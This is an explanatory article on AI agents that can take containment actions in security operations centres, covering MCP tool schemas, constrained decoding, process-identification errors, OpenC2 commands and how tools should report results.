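# AI agents with response tools in security operations: tool schemas, structured results and the risks of automated containment

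## What can an AI agent do in a security operations centre?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. An AI agent in a SOC is a language model that repeatedly reads security data, calls software tools and uses the results to choose its next step. Some tools only look up information. Others carry out containment actions, which stop an attack from spreading by, for example, cutting a server off from the network, ending a running program or disabling an employee's account. These actions can also halt ordinary business if the agent chooses the wrong target or acts at a bad time.

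Agents came to SOCs recently. According to Axios' *Microsoft injects AI agents into security tools* (2025), many established security companies had released AI assistants by March 2025, but only a few had released agents that could act on their own. Microsoft was about to preview eleven agents, six of its own and five from partners. Customers could set how much each agent could access and how independently it worked.

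### One alert, two machines

Suppose that the payments server for a company's online shop starts an unfamiliar program at two in the morning, and the program connects to an internet address that the server has never contacted before. An endpoint sensor, which is security software installed on the machine, records the program, the account that started it and the address it contacted. The sensor sends this telemetry to an endpoint detection and response (EDR) system, which compares activity on each machine with known attack patterns, raises an alert when something matches, and lets analysts act on the machine remotely. Extended detection and response (XDR) also covers email, user accounts and cloud services.

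The alert also goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from across the organisation and looks for links between them. In this case, it might connect the new process to a run of failed logins on the same server ten minutes earlier and move the alert up the queue. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked 444 security staff what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from endpoint software came first, at 86%, followed by automated SIEM alerts at 78% and user reports at 77%.

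*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the three tiers of analysts who usually handle alerts. Junior "Tier 1" analysts sort the alerts and discard false alarms, Tier 2 analysts investigate whatever Tier 1 passes up, and Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no alert has caught. There are so many alerts that real attacks get lost among false positives, and the monotony of Tier 1 work drives people to quit. Habibzadeh and colleagues see this backlog as the main opportunity for language models.

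Now suppose that an identical alert comes from an office laptop. On either machine, the strange program could belong to an intruder, or it could be a new backup tool that nobody mentioned to the SOC. If the analyst isolates the laptop by mistake, one employee loses an hour or so, whereas isolating the payments server by mistake stops the shop from taking money. Waiting is also riskier on the server, because an intruder there may be copying card numbers. The alert contains almost nothing to distinguish the two cases, so the analyst has to find out what the machine is for.

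### Fixed playbooks

SOCs automated part of this work well before language models. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks, which are sequences of steps written in advance. Palo Alto Networks' playbook *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint*, a typical example, isolates a machine. It accepts a device identifier, a host name or a network address, plus a choice between full isolation (the default) and selective isolation. Cisco's playbook *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* releases a machine from isolation. It builds an authorisation header and a request, sends the request, checks whether it succeeded, then either sets an output variable or reports an error.

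All the judgement is in the conditions that people put before those steps, such as "if the alert is severe and the machine is a workstation, isolate it". An engineer can read such a rule, test it and predict what it will do. But the rule covers only the situations its writer thought of. If an administrator has just installed the program that triggered the alert under an approved change, the playbook still isolates the machine unless someone wrote a branch for that case.

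A language model can handle the missing branch. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older software agents, which relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, with language-model agents that adapt to situations they were not built for. Given the alert from the payments server, a model can decide to look up the server's role, search the change records, and then read the ticket it finds there. This makes its behaviour less predictable. The path isn't written in advance, so nobody can review it beforehand, and the model may take a different one the next time the same alert arrives. Many designs therefore have the model choose what to do and a fixed playbook carry it out.

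### The agent loop and three kinds of power

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe the loop in four steps. The agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide what comes next. For the payments server, a run might go like this:

1. The model reads the alert and asks for the reputation of the program's file. The answer comes back "unknown".
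2. It asks what the machine does, and learns that it processes card payments.
3. It searches for recent logins and finds an administrator's account signing in from a country where the company has no staff.
4. It concludes that an attack is likely and asks for the server to be isolated.

The model acts on a server only indirectly, by producing a structured request, or tool call, in a format set by a tool schema. Ordinary software called the executor checks the request and carries it out. What the agent can do to the network therefore depends on which requests the executor will accept.

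Read access gives an agent the least power. The agent can search logs and look up machines, and its mistakes can affect the network only if people act on its summaries. Read access still exposes any confidential material in the logs. An agent with the power to recommend can name an action, but a person has to carry it out. Microsoft's version, called "guided response", lists steps for containing or repairing an incident, gives a reason for each, and leaves the decision to the analyst. An agent with the power to execute can act without a person's involvement unless the organisation adds an approval gate, which requires a named person to accept the action before it runs.

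Real products do not always fit into just one of these. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges whether certain alerts about email, cloud services and user accounts are real. The permissions Microsoft lists for it let it read security data and manage alerts, but not isolate a machine or disable an account. The agent leaves an incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat, but closes alerts itself when it decides they are false. Closing a true alert by mistake could leave an intruder undisturbed, so even with these limited permissions the agent has real power to execute.

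Nie and colleagues note that an agent that summarises alerts poses different safety risks from one that changes access policies or patches live code. They reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found that researchers had built agents that could act, but had not yet properly limited the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable.

### What containment breaks, and what can be undone

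Five actions make up most of what a SOC does to contain an attack. Nearly all of them have an "undo" function, but it restores less than it seems to, so the common division into reversible and irreversible actions is too simple.

| Action | Effect | What it can break | How far staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | Cuts the machine off from the network, usually leaving a channel to the security console | Every service the machine provides to others | Release normally restores the connection. It does not bring back transactions missed meanwhile |
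| Terminate a process | Ends a running program at once | Whatever the program was doing, and other programs that rely on it | Staff can restart the program, but the contents of its memory are gone |
| Quarantine a file | Moves the file to a locked store where nothing can run it | Any application that needs the file | Staff can usually put the file back. Work that failed in its absence needs repeating |
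| Disable an account | Stops the account from signing in | The owner's work, and any scheduled job or service that uses the account | An administrator can enable it again. Missed jobs need rerunning |
| Block an address | Stops traffic to and from a network address | Other machines or customers that share the address | Removing the block restores traffic, but not the connections that failed |

Isolation is the action with the best public documentation. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, in the Defender for Endpoint manual, explains that an isolated machine stays connected to the Defender service, so the SOC can keep monitoring it, and that staff can reconnect it "at any time". The same page lists exceptions. Machines that reach the internet through a web proxy might not recover from isolation, and those behind a full VPN tunnel lose contact with the Defender service. Isolating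 a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, also cuts off every virtual machine on it, so a request that names one computer may disconnect twenty. For machines that stop responding, Microsoft provides a script that forces their release from isolation, but it works only on certain versions of Windows and expires after three days.

An isolation order can also take effect after it is no longer needed. If the target is offline, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. An agent could order the isolation of an office laptop on Monday and an analyst could resolve the incident on Tuesday, but unless someone cancels the order, the laptop could still be isolated when its owner opens it on Wednesday.

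Blocking a machine by its address is risky because addresses change and machines can share them. For machines that lack its sensor, Defender has a "contain" action that makes every protected machine nearby block traffic to and from the contained one. If the contained machine changes its address, Defender updates the block, though this can take about five minutes. Defender also warns the user if another device has the same address, or if the target is a router through which other machines reach the network. A plain firewall rule typically gives no such warning.

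Suppose the payments server handles fifty payments a minute and stays isolated for forty minutes before an analyst finds that the cause was a harmless backup tool. One click reconnects the server but does not recover the 2,000 payments that failed in the meantime. Some customers will try again, and some will have bought elsewhere. Terminating the wrong process could be worse, because a payment program may hold half-finished transactions in memory that are lost when it restarts. Staff may then have to work out from other records which customers the bank has charged. Memory can also hold evidence, such as an intruder's passwords or code that never touched the disk. Terminating the process destroys that evidence, while isolation preserves it because the machine keeps running.

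Microsoft offers a narrower form of containment for servers that have to keep working, such as domain controllers, which handle sign-ins for a whole organisation. It blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic.

### What agents execute in 2026

Vendors make bold claims for AI agents. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* defines the subject as autonomous agents that detect, investigate and respond to threats "with minimal human intervention". In April 2025 George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said that its Charlotte AI "responds autonomously within expert-defined guardrails". The company's announcement of 2 September 2026 focused on investigation, promising teams of agents that examine endpoints, accounts, cloud services and networks at once and reach a verdict in minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026). Smaller firms focus on containment. *Blackpoint Cyber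 CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) describes an agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts that the vendor says can detect and contain an attack in as little as 21 seconds, with human oversight. Two days later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) noted that the agent is on general sale and acts only on high-confidence threats to accounts.

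Product documentation is more cautious than the marketing. Microsoft writes in its Security Copilot glossary that agents generate recommendations and may also perform limited actions, which require approval from a user or administrator.

The most detailed public account of containment without a person involves Microsoft Defender, which is a different kind of software from an AI agent. In a case Microsoft had put online by August 2026, Defender automatically isolated a machine at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file some time between 08:30 and 09:22. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20, the system decided on isolation at 09:25:02, and the machine was offline at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alert. The isolation itself took twelve seconds, and most of the rest was spent correlating the alerts and deciding. At least a minute, and possibly most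 of an hour, had already passed between the user opening the file and the first alert.

Microsoft attributes the decision to "AI-driven correlation" and does not describe a language model choosing among tools, so the case is good evidence that automatic containment can be fast but weak evidence about agents' judgement. The company says it holds the system to 99% precision, meaning that about one in a hundred isolated machines should not have been isolated. Precision does not count the compromised machines that the system never isolated. The feature covers only workstations, and each isolation expires automatically unless staff end it sooner.

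Surveys suggest that most teams still require a person to approve the AI's actions. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC could take some remedial actions independently, 70% said that it could act with human approval, and 13% said that it only recommended actions. The sample is large, with more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries, but Darktrace sells AI security products. Answers also varied by role: 18% of chief information security officers reported independent action, against 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the daily work. "Some remedial actions" might include deleting a phishing email, and "AI" covers much more than language models, so the share of teams that let a language-model agent isolate a server without approval is probably well below 14%.

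*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 39% of practitioners used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. All 536 respondents worked at organisations that were already adopting AI or planning to, so the figures for security teams in general are likely lower. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, which may partly explain why so few deployments are fully autonomous. Splunk's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, another vendor's research, found that 84% of organisations call their approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous. In Crowley's survey, 79% of teams used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow.

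So in late 2026 the two alerts would probably be handled differently. If a company had switched on Defender's automatic isolation, the system could take the office laptop offline within a few minutes, with no one awake, provided it rated an attack as likely enough. That feature doesn't cover the payments server, so an agent would most likely gather the evidence, recommend isolation and wait for an analyst to agree.

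## How does a tool schema turn a model's choice into a command?

A tool schema gives a tool's name, purpose and permitted parameters. The model reads the schema before it writes a request, and the executor checks the request against it. Most tool schemas use JSON Schema, a standard for specifying what a piece of JSON may contain. JSON is a plain-text format that stores data as named fields.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that fetches the tool definitions and sends requests to the server. In a SOC, the MCP server might be a small program that passes requests to the EDR system. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's 28 July 2026 version.

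### The path of one request

Isolating the payments server takes roughly these steps:

1. At the start of the run, the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns its tool definitions. The client adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, including its instructions and the alert.
2. The model investigates, decides on isolation, and writes a tool call that names `isolate_host` and gives its arguments.
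3. The executor parses the call, which means turning the text into data. A missing bracket stops the request here.
4. The executor validates the arguments against the schema.
5. The executor authorises the call by checking whether this agent may isolate this machine. If there is an approval gate, it waits for the named person.
6. The executor translates the call into the EDR system's own command. The EDR system passes that to the endpoint sensor, and the sensor blocks the server's network traffic.

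The executor then sends a result back to the model, in a format that can have a schema of its own.

The client and the server usually share the executor's work. MCP requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit how often a client can call a tool. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user the arguments before calling the tool. The server's checks matter more, because a badly written client might skip its own.

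A server can also return a different tool list depending on the request's credentials, so an agent that only sorts alerts might not be given `isolate_host`. The server must still refuse that agent's call to the tool, since a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between client and server can block `isolate_host` without reading the rest of the message.

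### A schema for isolating a host

A short definition of the tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "isolate_host",
  "description": "Cut one machine off from the network. The security console can still reach it. Copy host_id from the alert.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "host_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{8}(-[0-9a-f]{4}){3}-[0-9a-f]{12}$"
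      },
      "isolation_type": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["full", "selective"]
      },
      "duration_minutes": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 5,
        "maximum": 240
      }
    },
    "required": ["host_id", "isolation_type", "duration_minutes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The description is for the model, which uses it to decide when the tool is appropriate. The software that validates the request ignores it and applies only the rules in `inputSchema`:

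| Keyword | What it requires | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | A particular kind of value, such as text or a whole number | `duration_minutes` is `"60"`, which is text because of the quotation marks |
| `required` | The listed fields must be present | The request leaves out `duration_minutes` |
| `enum` | One value from a fixed list | `isolation_type` is `"total"` |
| `pattern` | Text that matches a regular expression, a formula for permitted characters | `host_id` is `"PAYMENTS-01"`, a name instead of an ID |
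| `minimum`, `maximum` | A number within a range | `duration_minutes` is `6000` |
| `additionalProperties: false` | No fields beyond those in `properties` | The request adds `"dry_run": true` |

Two of these rules are easy to get wrong. A schema without `required` accepts an empty request, because listing a field under `properties` does not make it compulsory. A pattern without `^` at the start and `$` at the end accepts any text that contains a match, such as a valid ID followed by a second one.

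The last row of the table is the most important for containment. JSON Schema permits unlisted fields by default. Suppose the model adds a `dry_run` field, which other tools use to request a simulation. Under the default, the validator accepts the field, the executor ignores it, and the payments server goes offline. If `additionalProperties` is set to false, the validator rejects the request.

Under MCP, a call that passes all of these checks looks like this, leaving out some required metadata about the client and the protocol version:

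```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "isolate_host",
    "arguments": {
      "host_id": "7b1e4c52-9d0a-4f36-8a57-2c9be0f1d643",
      "isolation_type": "full",
      "duration_minutes": 60
    }
  }
}
```

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents some of the mistakes that a validator would find only after the model had made them. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Software converts the schema into a grammar, tracks how much of the request is complete, and rules out every next token that would break the schema.

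If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, the decoder gives each permitted token the new probability *p(t)* / *P(A)*, where *P(A)* is the total probability of the tokens in *A*. Every other token gets zero. The model then continues from the token the decoder picks.

Suppose the model has written `"isolation_type": "` and gives a probability of 0.5 to "none", 0.3 to "full" and 0.2 to "selective". The schema doesn't allow "none", so the decoder removes it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which raises "full" to 0.6 and "selective" to 0.4. The request will now be valid, but it will order the machine to be isolated when the model's most probable answer was not to isolate it. A model therefore needs an easy way to decline before it starts writing the call, such as a separate tool for passing the case to an analyst.

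Required fields can cause a similar problem. If the model doesn't have the server's ID, constrained decoding still makes it fill the field with the right pattern of digits and letters, so it may invent an ID. The executor can catch an invented ID by looking it up in the company's inventory, but that check would not catch the ID of a real machine that has nothing to do with the alert.

The executor has to validate the request even when the model's provider offers constrained decoding. Providers may enforce only part of JSON Schema, and a model that reaches its output limit can stop halfway through a request. A different client could also send the server a request generated without constrained decoding.

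### Valid requests for the wrong process

Now suppose that the SOC wants to keep the payments server online and end only the strange program. A simple schema for `terminate_process` needs two fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "host_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{8}(-[0-9a-f]{4}){3}-[0-9a-f]{12}$"
    },
    "pid": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
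  },
  "required": ["host_id", "pid"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `pid` is the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. If the strange program is process 4812 and the model writes 4182, the request is still valid. If 4182 is the payment software, the sensor ends that instead.

The model can also copy the process number correctly and still terminate the wrong program. Imagine that the sensor reports the strange program as process 4812 at 2:00, and the model reads the number while it is still correct. The program exits four minutes later. The payment software then starts a new process, and the operating system reuses the number 4812 for it. At 2:10 an analyst approves the agent's request, which passes every check, and the executor terminates part of the payment system.

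*Endpoint response actions*, part of the manual for Elastic's security software, recommends identifying processes by "entity ID", which may be more reliable than using process numbers. Each entity ID is unique on its machine, whereas process numbers can be reused. Linux normally assigns numbers in ascending order and starts again when it reaches a limit, while Windows can reuse a number soon after a program exits. A fixed rule that acts within a second of an alert runs little risk of targeting the wrong process. An agent that investigates for several minutes and then waits for approval runs a much higher risk, so an approval gate can make this error more likely.

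Current products still accept process numbers alone. Trellix's *KillProcessByPID reaction* (2026) describes a command whose only argument is the process number. Elastic's *Automated response actions* explains how a detection rule can pass the number from an alert directly to the command that ends the process.

Other ways of identifying a process have weaknesses too. Trellix's *Kill process* lets an analyst identify a process by its number, name, file path or hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so two different files almost never share one. It identifies the program file well but can't distinguish between running copies of the same program. If an intruder's script runs in PowerShell, the standard Windows tool for administrators, its process has the same hash as every legitimate PowerShell session on the machine. Names are weaker still because an intruder can choose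 them. Yet a name is the only identifier Elastic's interface accepts for machines running SentinelOne's sensor, according to Elastic's *Terminate a process*.

### A stricter schema, checked against the live machine

A better `terminate_process` asks for several identifiers at once:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "host_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{8}(-[0-9a-f]{4}){3}-[0-9a-f]{12}$"
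    },
    "pid": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "started_at": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}T[0-9:]{8}[.][0-9]{3}Z$"
    },
    "sha256": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{64}$" }
  },
  "required": ["host_id", "pid", "started_at", "sha256"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The host ID comes from the security system's inventory and stays the same when the machine's name or network address changes. The process number and start time together identify one run of one program, because a program that reuses the number will have started later. The hash (SHA-256 is a common type) confirms which program file was run.

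These extra fields do nothing unless software compares them with the machine as it is now. A record from ten minutes ago would still list the old process 4812. The executor should therefore send all four values to the endpoint sensor, which can make the comparison on the machine itself:

1. The sensor confirms that its own ID matches `host_id`.
2. It asks the operating system for a direct reference to process 4812. Windows and recent versions of Linux both provide references that keep pointing to the same process even if it exits.
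3. It compares that process's start time and file hash with the request.
4. If both match, it ends the process through the reference. If either differs, it does nothing and reports the mismatch.

Without the reference, the right process could exit just after the comparison, and another could take its number before the sensor sends the order.

Small differences in how systems record data can make the comparison fail even when the target is correct. If the alert rounds the start time to the nearest second and the sensor keeps milliseconds, the two will rarely match, so the executor needs the exact value the sensor first recorded. The hash should also be the one from when the program started, because malicious programs sometimes delete or replace their own files, and a new hash of whatever is on the disk might be for a different file.

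The model now has to copy a 64-character hash and a long timestamp, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Such a mistake is much safer than a wrong process number, because the values will not match and the sensor will reject the request. But an intruder's program will then keep running until someone corrects the request.

An entity ID avoids most of the copying because the model passes one value and the security system looks up the rest. Elastic's interface accepts either an entity ID or a process number, but not both, so a caller can't use one to check the other. Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends a similar method for any tool that has to remember something between calls. A search tool could store the four values under a short random code, called a handle, and return it to the model to pass to `terminate_process`. MCP servers have relied more on handles since July, when the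 standard dropped the sessions that had linked one request to the next, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Knowing a handle should not give an agent permission to use it, so the server needs to check the agent's authority on every call.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security advice published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, recommends validating every tool call against a schema, the expected range of values, and the context in which the software will use them. The live comparison partly checks the context, but it cannot establish that the process is malicious. If the model mistakes the payment software for the intruder's program and copies all four values from the payment software's record, the values will match and the sensor will end the payment software.

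### Tool definitions in MCP

Under the July 2026 specification, a tool definition has a name and an `inputSchema`. It can also include a display title, icons, an `outputSchema` for results, and annotations about how the tool behaves. The standard's pages are inconsistent about whether a description is optional, but a model has little information about the tool without one.

Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may offer tools with the same name. A SOC could easily have one `isolate_host` from its EDR vendor and another from its firewall vendor, with different effects. MCP recommends that clients add a prefix to tell such tools apart. The NSA describes attackers exploiting name collisions to get their own code loaded in place of the intended tool.

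The new version also lets designers write more precise rules. According to an accepted Model Context Protocol proposal, input schemas could previously contain only `type`, `properties` and `required`, but can now use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including conditions. A designer could limit full isolation to 60 minutes and allow selective isolation to last four hours. The proposal's example is a tool that accepts either an ID or a name. That is convenient for a search, but in `terminate_process` it would let the model choose the name, which is the weaker identifier. Older clients may not enforce the new keywords, which is another reason for the server to validate every request.

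Richer schemas also bring some risks. A schema can link to another schema at a web address, and such a link in a malicious definition could make the client request pages from inside the company's network. MCP therefore forbids clients and servers from following these links automatically. It also recommends limiting a schema's size and complexity, because checking a very complex one can tie up a processor.

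A server can change its tools after a customer has approved them. The server should notify clients that have asked for updates, but the NSA warns that changes often take effect without anyone's approval and that users may not notice. For example, a tool that could only look up machines when the customer approved it might later be able to isolate them.

### Four behaviour hints

MCP's annotations include four hints about what a tool does. The Model Context Protocol blog lists them with their worst-case defaults, which apply when a server leaves a hint blank. The last two columns show reasonable values for the tools above, using the stricter version of `terminate_process`.

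| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | `isolate_host` | `terminate_process` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, instead of only adding something | true | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | true | false | false |

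The value of `idempotentHint` depends on how each tool is designed. Sending the same `isolate_host` request twice could restart the 60-minute timer and keep the server offline for longer. Specifying an end time instead of a duration would prevent this. Repeating the simple `terminate_process` could end a new program that had taken the old process's number, whereas the stricter version would find no match and do nothing. The hint only describes this behaviour. As the NSA points out, MCP doesn't make any tool idempotent, and developers can easily overlook the problem.

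People disagreed about the hints from the start because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked how a client would use a hint it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title.

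As a compromise, the specification defines all annotations as hints. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The maintainers defend this approach by arguing that many servers are trustworthy. A company that runs its own MCP server behind a login can use the hints, along with other information in its security policy, to decide which tools need a confirmation step. The maintainers agree that hints do not enforce anything. If safety depends on an annotation being true, they recommend putting the control elsewhere, such as in the authorisation system or the network.

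Hosmer seems to be right about the four hints when the server is untrusted, and the defaults help to show why. A careful client already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and unsafe to repeat, so a hint that confirms this adds nothing. Only a hint that the tool is safer could change what the client does, and a dishonest server would send that hint. In the official TypeScript SDK, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* likewise states that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

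A SOC will usually trust the MCP server, because it wrote the software itself or bought it from its security vendor. For a SOC, the bigger weakness is that hints describe a tool without considering its arguments. `isolate_host` has the same four hint values whether the target is an office laptop or the payments server, although a mistake on the payments server would do far more harm. A client that relies on hints alone must ask for approval in both cases or in neither. The maintainers are considering hints that software would compute when a call arrives, which might help, but even the existing hints have been adopted unevenly so far. No MCP client lets users filter tools by their hints. The closest thing in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on.

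### OpenC2, an earlier command language

Security teams had a typed language for commands before models could use tools. Open Command and Control (OpenC2) comes from OASIS, an industry standards body, and OASIS approved its first specifications in July 2019. Its purpose is to let one program give orders to security products from many vendors. An order to isolate the payments server for an hour could look like this, with the time in milliseconds:

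```json
{
  "action": "contain",
  "target": {
    "device": { "device_id": "7b1e4c52-9d0a-4f36-8a57-2c9be0f1d643" }
  },
  "args": { "duration": 3600000 },
  "profile": "er"
}
```

Every command has one action and one target. The draft of version 2.0, which OASIS published in May 2024, lists 20 actions, including `deny`, `contain`, `stop` and `restore`, and allows no others. Vendors can add new kinds of target through "profiles", which adapt the language to a type of product. The `er` profile is for endpoint response. A program can query a product for the combinations of action and target it supports, much as an MCP client requests a list of tools.

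OpenC2's fixed list of actions makes security policies easier to write, because a rule that covers `contain` for a device applies to every product that uses OpenC2. In MCP, whoever writes the server chooses the tool names, so a policy may have to cover both `isolate_host` and `quarantine_device` if two vendors name the same action differently.

The OpenC2 specification assumes that someone has already detected the event and decided to act, that the action is justified, and that both sides have proved their identity and authority. The model reads an MCP tool definition earlier, while it is still choosing what to do, and the tool's description can influence that choice. The two could be used together, with the model calling `isolate_host` and the executor checking the call and translating it into an OpenC2 command.

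Typed commands had trouble identifying targets long before language models were involved. An OpenC2 command to stop a process uses its single target for the process, which leaves no obvious place to name the machine. MartinEvandt, a user of the endpoint profile, asked in *Action/Target pairs and Actuator specifiers not granular enough* for a way to specify the machine and, for cloud products, the customer. In *fw question regarding construction of an openc2 command*, a developer on the OASIS mailing list had the same difficulty with quarantining a file on a particular computer.

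The process target is also fairly weak. It can include a process number, a name, a command line and the hash of the program file, but it has no field for the start time. All fields are optional, so a target with only a process number is valid. According to the specification, checking a message's structure may not be enough to show that it meets an application's needs.

Its defaults are less cautious than MCP's. A command with no duration or end time lasts indefinitely, so an isolation order without either would keep the payments server offline until someone reversed it. If a product supports several profiles and a command doesn't name one, the product carries out the command under every profile that recognises it.

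OpenC2 does more than MCP to protect messages in transit. It recommends a digital signature on each message, unless something else already proves who sent it and that nobody has altered it. MCP relies on encrypting the connection. The NSA suggests adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages, so that an attacker who copied Monday's order to isolate the payments server could not resend it on Friday.

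## What should a tool report back after it has acted?

After an agent asks to isolate the payments server, it learns the outcome only from the result that the executor returns. Many tools return something like this:

```json
{ "success": true, "message": "Host isolated successfully" }
```

"Success" here could mean any of four things:

| Meaning | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
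| Accepted | The EDR system has recorded the order | The server may be offline, or someone may cancel the order |
| Sent | The order has left for the endpoint sensor | The sensor may never receive it |
| Executed | The sensor has reported that it blocked the traffic | The block may miss some traffic or end early |
| Confirmed | A separate check has found the server cut off | The server's state may change after the check |

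An agent that takes "accepted" for "confirmed" may close the incident while an intruder is still copying card numbers.

### Defender's action record

To isolate a machine through Defender for Endpoint, a program sends a comment and an isolation type to a web address that includes the machine's ID. According to Microsoft, a successful call returns the code `201 Created` and a record called a machine action. The code confirms only that the record exists. For the payments server, the record might begin like this, with a few fields left out:

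```json
{
  "id": "c41d7a90-52be-4e0b-9f13-86a0d27be5f4",
  "type": "Isolate",
  "scope": "Full",
  "requestorComment": "act-7731: suspected intruder",
  "status": "Pending",
  "machineId": "3fa94c07d1be52886e0f7ab3c9d4125f60e8b71a",
  "computerDnsName": "payments-01",
  "creationDateTimeUtc": "2026-12-05T02:06:12Z",
  "lastUpdateDateTimeUtc": "2026-12-05T02:06:12Z"
}
```

Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists six values for `status`: `Pending`, `InProgress`, `Succeeded`, `Failed`, `TimeOut` and `Cancelled`. The caller has to keep requesting the record until the status is final. In the example in Microsoft's *Get machineAction API*, the record is last updated 66 seconds after it is created. The same page limits callers to 100 requests a minute, so a program that checked each of two isolations once a second would exceed that. Ordinary software can do the polling, as in Palo Alto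 Networks' *Microsoft Defender Advanced Threat Protection Get Machine Action Status*, which is a fixed playbook.

According to Microsoft's *Cancel machine action API*, a caller can cancel an action only before it reaches a final state. After that, undoing an isolation requires a separate release order with its own record.

The record has no field for the reason an action failed or for the machine's current state. The machine's state matters when it stays offline past Defender's three-day limit, because Microsoft then tells administrators to reissue the order once the machine is active. Red Canary's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail* describes a customer whose machine came back online after the deadline and was not isolated. Some other EDR products keep trying indefinitely, which avoids that problem but could isolate a machine months after anyone wanted it isolated.

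Vendors also use the same words differently. Trend Micro defines "Successful" as the successful execution of a command, but warns that the status may apply only to the managing server and not show whether the endpoint sensor carried out the command. An executor that works with several products should therefore translate their statuses into its own terms. An order that covers several machines also needs a separate outcome for each. Elastic's *Isolate an endpoint* includes fields that show whether the action succeeded or was cancelled on each machine.

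### A better result

Once the isolation is complete, a more useful result for the payments server would be:

```json
{
  "action_id": "act-7731",
  "target": {
    "host_id": "7b1e4c52-9d0a-4f36-8a57-2c9be0f1d643",
    "name": "payments-01",
    "role": "card payments"
  },
  "requested_state": "isolated",
  "status": "succeeded",
  "observed_state": "isolated",
  "observed_at": "2026-12-05T02:07:31Z",
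  "error_code": null,
  "reverse_with": {
    "tool": "release_host",
    "arguments": {
      "host_id": "7b1e4c52-9d0a-4f36-8a57-2c9be0f1d643"
    }
  }
}
```

The executor fills in `target` from the company's inventory. If the model copies the wrong ID for a laptop it was supposed to isolate, it may be able to detect the mistake from the name and role.

`observed_state` should come from a check made after the action. The executor could confirm that the endpoint sensor is still reporting, then try to connect to the server from another machine. If the sensor is reporting but the connection fails, the server is probably isolated, whereas a failed connection alone could mean that it has crashed. While Defender is still isolating the server, the result would have the status `in_progress` and the observed state `not_isolated`. The schema should also allow `unknown` for both fields, for cases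 where the executor can't determine the value.

Software should base its decisions on `error_code` rather than the wording of a message. Microsoft's *Handling REST API errors* warns that the messages in Defender's error responses are free text that can change.

The `reverse_with` field contains the exact call an analyst needs to release the server. Defender's isolation call has no duration parameter, so if the agent's tool offers `duration_minutes`, the executor has to schedule the release itself, and the result should include the planned release time.

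### Results and errors in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a result that follows the tool's `outputSchema` goes in a field called `structuredContent`. Under the current MCP rules, the server must follow this schema, and clients should validate the result before passing it to the model. A schema for the result above could restrict `observed_state` to "isolated", "not_isolated" and "unknown".

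Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has allowed structured results to be any JSON value, such as a plain list of machines. Older clients may accept only an object with named fields, so a server that returns a list must also send it as text.

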